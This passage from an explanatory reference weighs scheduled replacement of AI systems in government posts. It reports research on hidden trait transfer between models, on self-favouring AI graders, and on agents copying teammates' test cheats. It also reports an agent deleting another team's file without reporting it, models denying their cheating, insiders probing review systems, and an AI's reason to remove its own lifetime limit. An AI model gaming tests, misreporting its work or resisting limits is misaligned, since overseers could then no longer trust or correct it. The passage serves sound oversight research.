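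The researchers repeated this with other animals and with trees. The student named the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite, named the first teacher's favourite 12% of the time, so training on numbers alone cannot explain the difference.

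Harmful traits passed from teacher to student in the same way. One student became misaligned after training on numbers from a misaligned teacher, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Another became misaligned after training on a misaligned teacher's written reasoning, which the researchers had filtered to keep only correct and harmless examples. Neither the researchers nor the AI classifiers they tried could reliably find the trait in the data.

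### Why the starting point matters

The effect mostly did not occur when the teacher and student had different *base models*, the partly trained models that developers adapt into finished products. Training on numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not one based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version.

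Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this. In its simplest form, teacher and student start with the same weights, and a small change *d* to the teacher's weights gives it the trait. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jd*, where *J* records how much each output changes with each weight. Training the student to shrink the squared difference moves its weights in the direction *JᵀJd*. To see whether that is also the direction of *d*, multiply the two together:

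dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0

The result cannot be negative, so a small training step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. If the student and teacher start with different weights, most of the difference in their outputs comes from that, and there is no particular reason to expect training to move the student towards the trait. The theorem doesn't establish how much of the trait the student will pick up.

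The published version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, loosens the limit slightly to include base models that are the same or "behaviourally matched". It recommends that safety evaluations examine the origins of a model and its training data as well as the model's behaviour. For a replacement model, that means checking whether it shares a base model with the old one, which people outside the company often cannot do.

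### Can traits cross between model families?

Later experiments have found some transfer between different base models, though usually much less. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen teacher instructed to love cats wrote a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them named cats in 57–80% of its answers. A student based on Meta's Llama named them in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before the training. But *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between Qwen and another family, OLMo, for cats, dogs or tigers.

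Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied what the teacher and student models had in common. They trained thousands of students, using small models mostly from the Pythia family. The table shows how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did, and the typical increase in those students' probability of naming it.

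| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared base is therefore not necessary, but it makes a large difference when the student learns from the teacher's text. It mattered less in another kind of distillation, in which the student writes the text and learns to match the probability the teacher gives to each possible next word. The preference then passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the 30, the teacher passed on more of the preference than a teacher with the student's own base did. Much of this transfer came through the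 teacher's probabilities for animal names, which the student learned even where the text mentioned no animals. Removing those names sharply reduced the effect. Companies can see all these probabilities for their own models, so they can easily use this method when one of their models trains the next.

Traits may also pass between model families more readily through meaningful text than through lists of numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites a study by Draganov and colleagues in which a trait passed between families through ordinary language. Skills seem to transfer less well. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student trained on a teacher's answers to unrelated questions became about 17 percentage points better at counting letters, but a student from another family did not improve.

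The effect may not be strong in practice. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it depended on a training method that saves computing resources by leaving a model's weights unchanged and learning a small adjustment to them. The effect disappeared when they retrained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find it after full retraining, but in a much smaller model. The effect could also depend on the wording around a question. One student model answered "wolf" about 50% of the time when the test used the same background instructions as the training, and 13% of the time with no instructions.

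Most of these studies also measure only how often a student names an animal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that a student could acquire the concept of an owl, and so mention owls more, without coming to prefer them. The misaligned students are better evidence that a disposition can pass from teacher to student. None of these experiments traced a trait from a commercial model into its replacement, so hidden carry-over between successive products is a plausible risk that has not been observed.

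### How much of the work do current models do?

OpenAI's researchers delegate work to *agents*, models that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks also changed, so researchers may simply have become better at choosing what to delegate.

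Researchers told OpenAI that people had come up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training. They still complained about the agents' research judgement.

Anthropic measures how much of its work AI does, not how often AI succeeds. In August 2026 Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology report, explains that Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carried them out, and a separate Claude grader rated how automated each one was. The grader found no task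 that Claude did fully autonomously.

An old model may do a large share of the work on its successor without having much influence over the successor's character. OpenAI's agents did best at monitoring training runs, with an estimated success rate of 79%, and much worse at writing the code that serves models to users, at 25%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Watching for crashed runs gives an agent little chance to shape what the new model will do, far less than writing training examples or scoring answers does. The headline figures do not separate these two kinds of work.

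People also check only a small part of what agents do. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 records of agent activity for a closer look each week and passes the 50 or so most urgent to human reviewers. Automated systems therefore do most of the checking, and they need to be independent of the agents they check.

### Graders that prefer their own kind

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. They can use the scores to choose which version of a model to release, or as the reward in training. If the grader gives higher scores to answers like its own, it will also favour successors that resemble it.

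*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that AI graders gave higher scores to models that resembled them. The researchers measured resemblance by how often two models gave the same answers, including the same wrong ones. They adjusted for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, because two excellent models agree on most questions simply by being right.

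*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) also found that models favor their own answers. Several models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own, and each placed its own answer higher than outside graders did. The Qwen model's answers came first in fewer than 1% of rankings, yet it still ranked them higher than the others did. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so the bias came mostly from something in the text.

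A grader may prefer answers from its own model family because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes earlier studies that tried to rule out this explanation. One used tasks with checkable answers, another adjusted for quality and still found a family bias, and a third found the bias even when graders had to follow a detailed marking scheme. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested graders that handle images and found that every one favoured its own output. In nine of twelve comparisons between different Qwen-based models, the grader also favoured the related model's output. The bias varied in size, and GPT-4o's was fairly small.

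These experiments compared finished answers. They did not train a new model on a biased grader's scores and then measure whether it became more like the grader. It probably would, because training repeats a small preference many times, but that is an inference.

A grader from another company should reduce favouritism, but it may miss some of the same faults as the old model. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable, including across companies. Suppose, for illustration, that the old model misses 10% of a new model's faults and a second checker also misses 10%. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of faults get past both. If the second checker still misses 10% overall but misses half of the faults that the old model missed, 5% get past both. Different companies train on much of the same public text, which may be one reason for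 the overlap.

### Agents that copy a teammate's cheat

A new agent can also pick up bad habits from the agents it works with. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on *reward hacking*, which means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each agent received a programming problem with one test that expected a wrong answer. If a test expects 7 when the right answer is 8, correct code fails it, and an agent can pass only by cheating, for example by adding a rule that returns 7 for that input. The agents had instructions not to do this, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

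Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's code, marked "accepted" if it had passed the tests. The share who cheated was

- 33% in the first round, when the record was still empty;
- 4% when the record held only honest work;
- 94% when it held a teammate's accepted cheat.

The 33% came largely from a sentence telling team members that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave the same sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 team members with an empty record cheated.

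Catching a cheat did not always stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record copied it. A rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass the test, even if it is labelled as rejected. Warnings from an honest teammate worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, while 82% copied an accepted one.

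Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Some models resisted, including Claude Opus 5.5, which saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. But another model from the same company won't necessarily resist. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

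Outside Vaid's experiments, the evidence is less clear. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how fraudulent proofs spread through a library shared by a team of Google DeepMind research agents. The first agent to find the trick saved it in its own memory for future runs. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says it is not yet clear how strongly bad behaviour spread in recent cases. In one case, agents probably found a message board full of exploits only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have encouraged the cheating but not started it.

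### Replacing agents one at a time

A company that replaces the agents in a team one by one keeps the work going, but each newcomer joins a group with established habits. Vaid's results suggest that a single bad example is enough to pass on a bad habit. With no accepted cheat in the record, 9% of agents based on GPT-4.1 cheated. One accepted cheat raised this to 86%, and three raised it to 94%. If six old agents had all left accepted cheats behind, removing five of the six would do little to keep the next newcomer from cheating.

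An agent's own history also affects whether it cheats. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, although the record was now empty. The rate was 32% among agents whose first problem had also come with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over the new problem with only its predecessor's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively. Changing agents removed most of the difference, even though both agents ran on the same weights. This is more encouraging than the experience of Serbian customs, where corrupt networks survived the transfer of their members.

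The fresh agent had an empty record, however, whereas a replacement in a working team would usually inherit the old code, library and messages. Replacing the agent may then achieve less than correcting what it reads. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so most agents still cheated. Deleting the cheat might work better, but Vaid did not test that. None of the 17 experiments replaced a team's members one by one.

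## Whether and how AI systems could be rotated on a schedule

An organisation can replace an AI agent in seconds, but changing suppliers can take months. A rule for scheduled turnover therefore has to specify which part of an AI system must change. The human cases suggest that suppliers are more likely than models to become hard to remove. Simple arithmetic also suggests that occasionally switching to an unrelated model does more good than frequently upgrading within one model family.

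### Which causes of entrenchment apply to AI?

Six main advantages or motives have helped people stay in powerful posts or led them to misuse those posts. The table shows how far each applies to a deployed AI model and to the company that supplies it.

| Cause | Human example | AI model | AI supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal ties | An inspector befriends the firms | Weak, though stored notes can carry habits | Strong, between sales staff and officials |
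| Private knowledge | A veteran official knows more than new legislators | Limited, since staff can read its instructions and notes | Strong |
| Choice of successor | A president picks a protégé | Growing, as models help to train and grade new ones | Strong, since it builds the next version |
| Loyal constituency | A party machine campaigns for its patron | Strong for some popular models | Strong, among firms that build on its products |
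| Control of the rules | A president amends the constitution | Weak, unless it can change its own permissions | Moderate, through contract terms and lobbying |
| Hopes of a later job | A patent examiner favours a future employer | None | None |

A model's weights are normally the same on its ten-thousandth case as on its first, so repeatedly checking the same firms doesn't shift them in those firms' favor. The firms can still learn about the model, such as which phrases in an application tend to win approval. Many systems also keep notes from past tasks, and these can pass on bad habits, as the shared record did in Vaid's experiments.

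When an experienced official leaves, much of what they know goes too. An AI system's instructions and notes are easier to hand over, because anyone with permission can read them. But the supplier knows things that the customer cannot see, including how it trained the model and which faults it has found.

Models and suppliers can both gain a constituency with reason to oppose their replacement. GPT-4o's users got it restored within days of its removal, and contractors who had built Claude into their products faced costly changes when the Pentagon dropped it. A model could control its own rules only if someone gave it the means, for instance by letting an agent manage the accounts that set its permissions. Suppliers already write the terms of use and can lobby on the law.

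An AI supplier wants its contract renewed, much as an audit firm does, and the officials who choose the supplier may hope to work for it one day. Cooling-off rules for those officials would address that conflict of interest better than a term limit on the model.

### The same model in thousands of posts

Suppose an agency employs 1,000 inspectors, each with a 1% chance of being corrupt. About ten will be corrupt, and the other 990 may notice. If the agency replaces them with 1,000 copies of a model that has a 1% chance of a serious hidden fault, the expected number of faulty inspectors is still ten, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of a thousand. If the model does have the fault, every inspector shares it, and there is no honest colleague to notice.

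Rotating copies of the same AI model between posts does not remove a fault they share. A customs service can separate an officer from local traders by moving that officer to another port, but if every port uses the same model, the new copy is identical to the one it replaces. Using two unrelated models at once, each for half the cases, would halve the damage from a fault in either one. The agency could also compare their decisions, although models from different companies share some errors.

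Models don't age either, so they never reach a retirement age as judges do. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) consider what this could mean for a government run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Human regimes change partly because leaders die and their successors have other ideas. They cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite the researcher Anders Sandberg, who estimated that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. This is presumably because most dictators lose power in other ways first.

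A regime can fall when the soldiers and police it depends on rebel, but an AI-run regime might not need them. Its leaders could also store copies of the AI in many places, so that no accident or assassination would remove it.

People's goals change as they get older, go hungry, face social pressure or hear new arguments. An AI's goals might be more stable. Software can correct random errors by keeping several copies and going with the majority. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of an error, the chance that at least two are wrong is about 0.03%. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that this error correction does not stop a system's goals from shifting as it learns about the world. They suggest that a regime could often reset its AI to a tested state, or ask a fresh copy with the original goals to judge difficult cases.

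Resetting an AI system removes whatever it has acquired in use and restores its original goals, including any fault present on the first day, whereas rotation would replace those goals. An agency that resets a model every night therefore addresses the tenure effect but keeps the same model in place.

Finnveden and colleagues argue that such a regime could feasibly last for millions of years, without claiming that this is likely. Their argument depends on someone learning to reliably give AI systems chosen goals, which nobody can yet do. Today's suppliers replace their models so often that a single model is unlikely to stay in charge for decades. Their more relevant point is that a regime could become stable gradually, first securing itself for a few decades and then for longer. A rule that ends an AI's authority unless people actively renew it would give them regular chances to stop that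 process.

### When the government changes but the system stays

Elections replace an agency's leaders, but the AI system that screens its decisions may remain. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, argues that this continuity can help a new government that wants to abuse its power.

An agency that uses AI has to be able to defend its decisions in court, so it turns broad laws into thresholds, templates and recorded reasons. These create a fairly stable line between what passes review and what gets flagged, which Peterson calls the *alignment surface*. Insiders can find this line by submitting a decision, seeing why the system flagged it, rewording it and trying again.

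In Peterson's example, a government wants to turn a regulator against its opponents while appearing to obey the law. If the regulator had human staff, the government would have to persuade many officers, some of whom might refuse or talk to a journalist. An AI system could process a great many cases, generate plausible reasons for each and revise them until they passed.

Peterson models the chance that this kind of abuse succeeds, which in slightly different notation is

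p = 1 − e^−(a + bxc)

Here x is the share of official decisions that go through AI review, and c is how standardised the review is. a is the risk that would exist anyway, and b is how far safeguards fail to stop insiders from exploiting a standardised system. With invented values of 0.1 for a and 2 for b, an agency with x = 0.2 and c = 0.5 has a 26% chance of successful abuse. If x rises to 0.8 and c to 0.9, the chance is 79%.

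Standardisation also makes open law-breaking easier to catch. In the model, the first steps catch a lot of it and later steps add less, while the advantage to insiders keeps growing. Beyond some point, further standardisation can raise the total risk, because insiders can learn and reuse fixed criteria. Peterson does not conclude that agencies should keep fewer records, since records that help outside overseers still reduce abuse.

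This theory is not backed by data, and it partly depends on how much of the law remains open to argument. Peterson accepts that the effect can disappear if clearer rules reduce this ambiguity fast enough. Researchers could test the theory's prediction that, after a change of government, decisions that pass formal review but provoke public dispute will be more common in agencies with more standardised AI review.

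Changing the model might stop some of the insiders' tricks from working, just as a new auditor may test accounts that managers had thought safe. But if the agency keeps the old thresholds and templates, much of what insiders have learned will still be useful. Peterson also notes that attacks developed against one company's model sometimes work on another's.

Peterson proposes limiting how many versions an official can submit, separating the system that tests decisions from the one that carries them out, and making abuses quick to challenge and reverse. These remedies would probably do more than rotation, since they act directly on the trial and error. Scheduled turnover could help with a related problem. Peterson expects agencies that expand AI use in a crisis to undo only part of the expansion afterwards, because rebuilding their procedures is expensive. An expiry date would at least force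 them to decide whether to keep the rest.

### Staff who lose practice

An agency can switch off an AI system only if it has another one ready or its staff can still do the work. There is some evidence from medicine that skills fade quickly once people work with AI. Four centres in Poland began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies, but doctors still performed some examinations without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the centres adopted AI with those from the three months after.

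Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI. These were experienced doctors, so the fall is worrying. But the centres did not assign patients to the two periods at random, and doctors may have used the AI for patients who were more likely to have growths. The result is a good reason to test staff without AI, but weak evidence of how much skill they lose.

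Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, fears the same decline across whole governments. As officials leave more decisions to AI, they lose the expertise to challenge it, which makes further delegation seem sensible. In Sahoo's simulations, it takes 15 to 20 years for people's capacity to govern to fall too far to recover, or 25 to 35 years with the usual safeguards. These timelines follow from the simulations' assumptions, not from observation, so they are only illustrative. Sahoo proposes requiring human deliberation on some important decisions even when AI would be faster, a remedy that does not depend on the timelines.

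Rotation alone does not preserve these skills. If an agency switches from one AI system to another over a weekend, its staff get no practice working without either.

### How much does the successor inherit?

The formula for the best term length at the start of this reference assumed that each successor begins with none of the old capture. Suppose instead that it inherits a share *s* of whatever its predecessor had accumulated, and that capture then grows by one unit a year as before. After many changeovers, the level at the end of each term settles at some amount A. A successor starts with sA and adds T over its term, so

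A = sA + T, which gives A = T / (1 − s)

The inherited part, sA, is a cost in every year of the term. The average yearly cost therefore becomes

K/T + (T+1)/2 + sT/(1 − s)

where K is still the cost of each changeover. For example, with two-year terms and half the capture inherited, each successor starts with 2 units. Capture costs 3 in the first year and 4 in the second, and half of that 4 passes to the next successor. If K is 8, the changeover adds 4 a year, for an average of 7.5.

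The table gives the best results for terms of a whole number of years.

| Share inherited | Best term if K = 8 | Average yearly cost | Best term if K = 2 | Average yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 years | 4.5 | 2 years | 2.5 |
| 50% | 2 years | 7.5 | 1 year | 4 |
| 90% | 1 year | 18 | 1 year | 12 |

When successors inherit 90%, cutting the cost of each changeover from 8 to 2 lowers the average from 18 to 12. Keeping the cost at 8 but reducing the inherited share to 50% lowers the average from 18 to 7.5. With annual changes and 90% inherited, the average would be 10 even if replacement were free. It can therefore be worth paying more for an independent successor. If a successor that inherits 50% costs 16 to install, the best average is about 10.3, compared with 12 for one that costs 2 and inherits 90%.

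AI systems can be replaced more than once a year, which makes frequent replacement look better. With K at 2 and 90% of capture inherited, six-month terms lower the average to 9.25, because every changeover removes a tenth of the accumulated capture. If replacement were free and instant, an agency could remove nearly all capture by changing models constantly.

Doubling the number of upgrades within a model family would not remove twice as many faults. A fault that survives one upgrade because both models share a base will probably survive the next for the same reason. Switching to an unrelated model is more likely to remove it.

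Some faults also do not grow over time. A bias present at release may do the same harm every year the model is in use. The length of the term then matters very little, and the benefit of replacement depends almost entirely on whether the successor has the same bias.

Nobody has measured *s* for a commercial AI system. It is probably higher when the old model trains a new one from the same base, or when the new system reads the old one's records. If the concern is dependence on a supplier, *s* stays close to 100% when the upgrade comes from the same company.

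### Existing rules and proposals

Most existing measures limit how long an agent runs, require someone to recheck a model, or make replacement easier. They do not force an organisation to replace a model that has been in use for a set period.

Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, has proposed limiting the lifetimes of AI agents so that they do not keep acting long after their owners have stopped paying attention. He set out his concerns in *We Need to Control AI Agents Now*, a 2024 article in The Atlantic, and discussed possible controls in the podcast *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024). Data packets on the internet already have a similar limit. Each packet carries a counter that every router lowers by one, and a router discards the packet when the counter reaches zero, so lost packets do not circulate forever.

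A limited lifetime would stop a forgotten agent, but its owner could immediately start another with the same weights. Such a limit is therefore closer to a nightly reset than to a term limit.

Reliability is another reason to limit how long agents run. In *Mary, Mary, quite contrary, how long do your agents live?*, the investor Tomasz Tunguz asks whether an assistant that manages an employee's calendar should run for the employee's five years at a company or start afresh every day. He points out that as a conversation grows, models attend less reliably to the information in it.

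In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies, in memorandum M-25-22, to protect themselves against supplier lock-in when they buy AI. Agencies are to seek contract terms that let them move their data and models elsewhere and that require suppliers to pass on the knowledge needed to run the system. These terms lower K in the formula. They don't make an agency change supplier, and the Pentagon's seven-month replacement of Claude shows how much work can remain even when an agency is determined to switch.

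Banks have longer experience with models in sensitive roles, such as deciding who gets a loan. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervise American banks, published *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. They told banks to review each model at least once a year and to have it validated by people with some independence from those who built or used it. If a model works well, this kind of fresh review may be better than forcing its replacement.

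A stricter proposal would give a powerful AI a fixed life, so that it had no time to build up power. But an AI with a goal can usually achieve more of it by running longer, which gives it a reason to remove the limit. A series of short-lived AIs might also cooperate, each arranging matters to suit the next, much as Mexico's ruling party kept power through successive single-term presidents. People would need to enforce the limit from outside the system, for example with access credentials that expire unless a person renews them.

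### Could the replacement be worse?

A customer that already has the best available model can only switch to a worse one. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, shows how much worse the replacement could be. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, using 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeating each variant five times (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

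In one test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8%. A customer that replaced Astra with Neon would face ten times as much cheating if its own work resembled the test. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

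Models from the same supplier can cheat at different rates. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs, more than twice as often as Neon, although Gray Swan's entries for the two models are dated only six days apart.

Newer models are not always better. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports cheating in all its tests of what models can do. In its cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, according to the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (2026). With 475 runs for each model, those differences could easily be due to chance. CyberScoop reports that a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its ability, and that the researchers think training methods are responsible.

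These figures are a strong argument against switching on a fixed date regardless of the alternatives. But they also show the harm in never switching, since an agency that had settled on Gemini 3.8 Flash could greatly reduce cheating by changing systems. The sensible compromise is to hold a competition between the current system and outside rivals on a fixed date, and to require a change only if a rival passes the agency's own tests. The agency should keep its test questions private, as Gray Swan does, so that they stay out of training data.

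The agency can also gain some independence without replacing its best model. It could keep GPT-6.2 Astra for the main work and have another supplier's model check a sample of its decisions. The checker does not need to be as good at the work, as long as it catches mistakes that Astra misses. This is similar to surprise audits in companies, which are associated with shorter frauds and don't require replacing anyone.

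### What should change, and how often?

If only one part changes, the others may preserve the old problem. In the emissions experiment, rotating only the verifiers or only the officials made no clear difference, and an agency that installs a new model but keeps the old notes may see no clear difference either. But the parts need not all change on the same date. In the formula, the best term grows with the square root of the replacement cost, K, so a part that costs a hundredth as much to replace should change ten times as often, if harm builds up and carries over in the same way.

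These intervals are a reasonable starting point for a sensitive role, but they are judgements that no study has tested:

| Part | What a change removes | When |
|---|---|---|
| Current session | Errors that build up in a long conversation | After each task or each day |
| Access rights | Permissions that the system no longer needs | After three months, unless a person renews them |
| Stored memory | Bad examples and copied habits | Every six months |
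| Instructions and review criteria | Loopholes that insiders have learned | Every year |
| Weights | Faults of one particular model | When a better model passes the tests, with a review every year |
| Supplier | Faults shared across a model family, and commercial dependence | Open competition every three years |

Clearing the memory will also lose useful knowledge, such as which database always gives the wrong date. Staff can keep a short list of facts they have checked and clear the rest. They should archive the old notes where auditors can read them but the new system cannot.

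Neither the old model nor its supplier should grade the candidates to replace it, since AI graders tend to favour systems like themselves. The managers who use the system every day should not make the final choice, because they may prefer whichever candidate is most convenient or compliant. A separate office could set the pass mark before it sees any results. If several systems pass, the office could draw lots between them, as the Athenians did, which would give suppliers less reason to seek anyone's favour.

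The same office would decide what to do if no rival passes. It could let the current supplier stay for another year, but it should have to publish its reasons and should not be able to grant repeated extensions. Poland's president could extend judges' terms without giving reasons, and a similar power here would let officials reward a supplier for cooperating.

An agency can't rely on the outgoing model's account of its work. Zhidongxi reports that in AISI's tests, models did not always admit to cheating when asked, and reading their written reasoning did not reveal every case. The agency needs logs that the system could not edit, and an unrelated model or a person to re-examine a random sample of past cases.

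The sample can be fairly small. If 1% of the old decisions were wrong, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one error. If the checker recognises only half the errors it sees, the agency needs about 600 cases for the same chance of finding one. The sample should include cases that the old system approved without comment, because nobody has examined those.

The loan officers who expected a successor wrote more honest reports. A model with fixed weights may not respond to the prospect of a successor, but its supplier might, because it would know that a competitor would read the model's work. To get that benefit, the agency would have to announce the check in advance and publish the results.

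To stay able to work without the AI system, staff could handle a small random share of cases themselves, perhaps one in twenty, while someone measures how well they do. Random selection matters because staff who handle only easy cases will not stay in practice for hard ones. The agency could also switch the system off for a day once or twice a year. In a hospital or an emergency service, where a mistake could kill someone, staff would do better to practise on old cases whose outcomes they don't know.

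As in term-limited legislatures, a schedule like this also gives more influence to whoever stays. An agency that changes models every few years may come to depend on the contractor that connects them to its systems. Palantir's Maven system remained in place while the Pentagon replaced the Claude model inside it. The competition every three years should cover the contractor too, and some of the agency's own engineers need to understand the connections well enough to do without the contractor.
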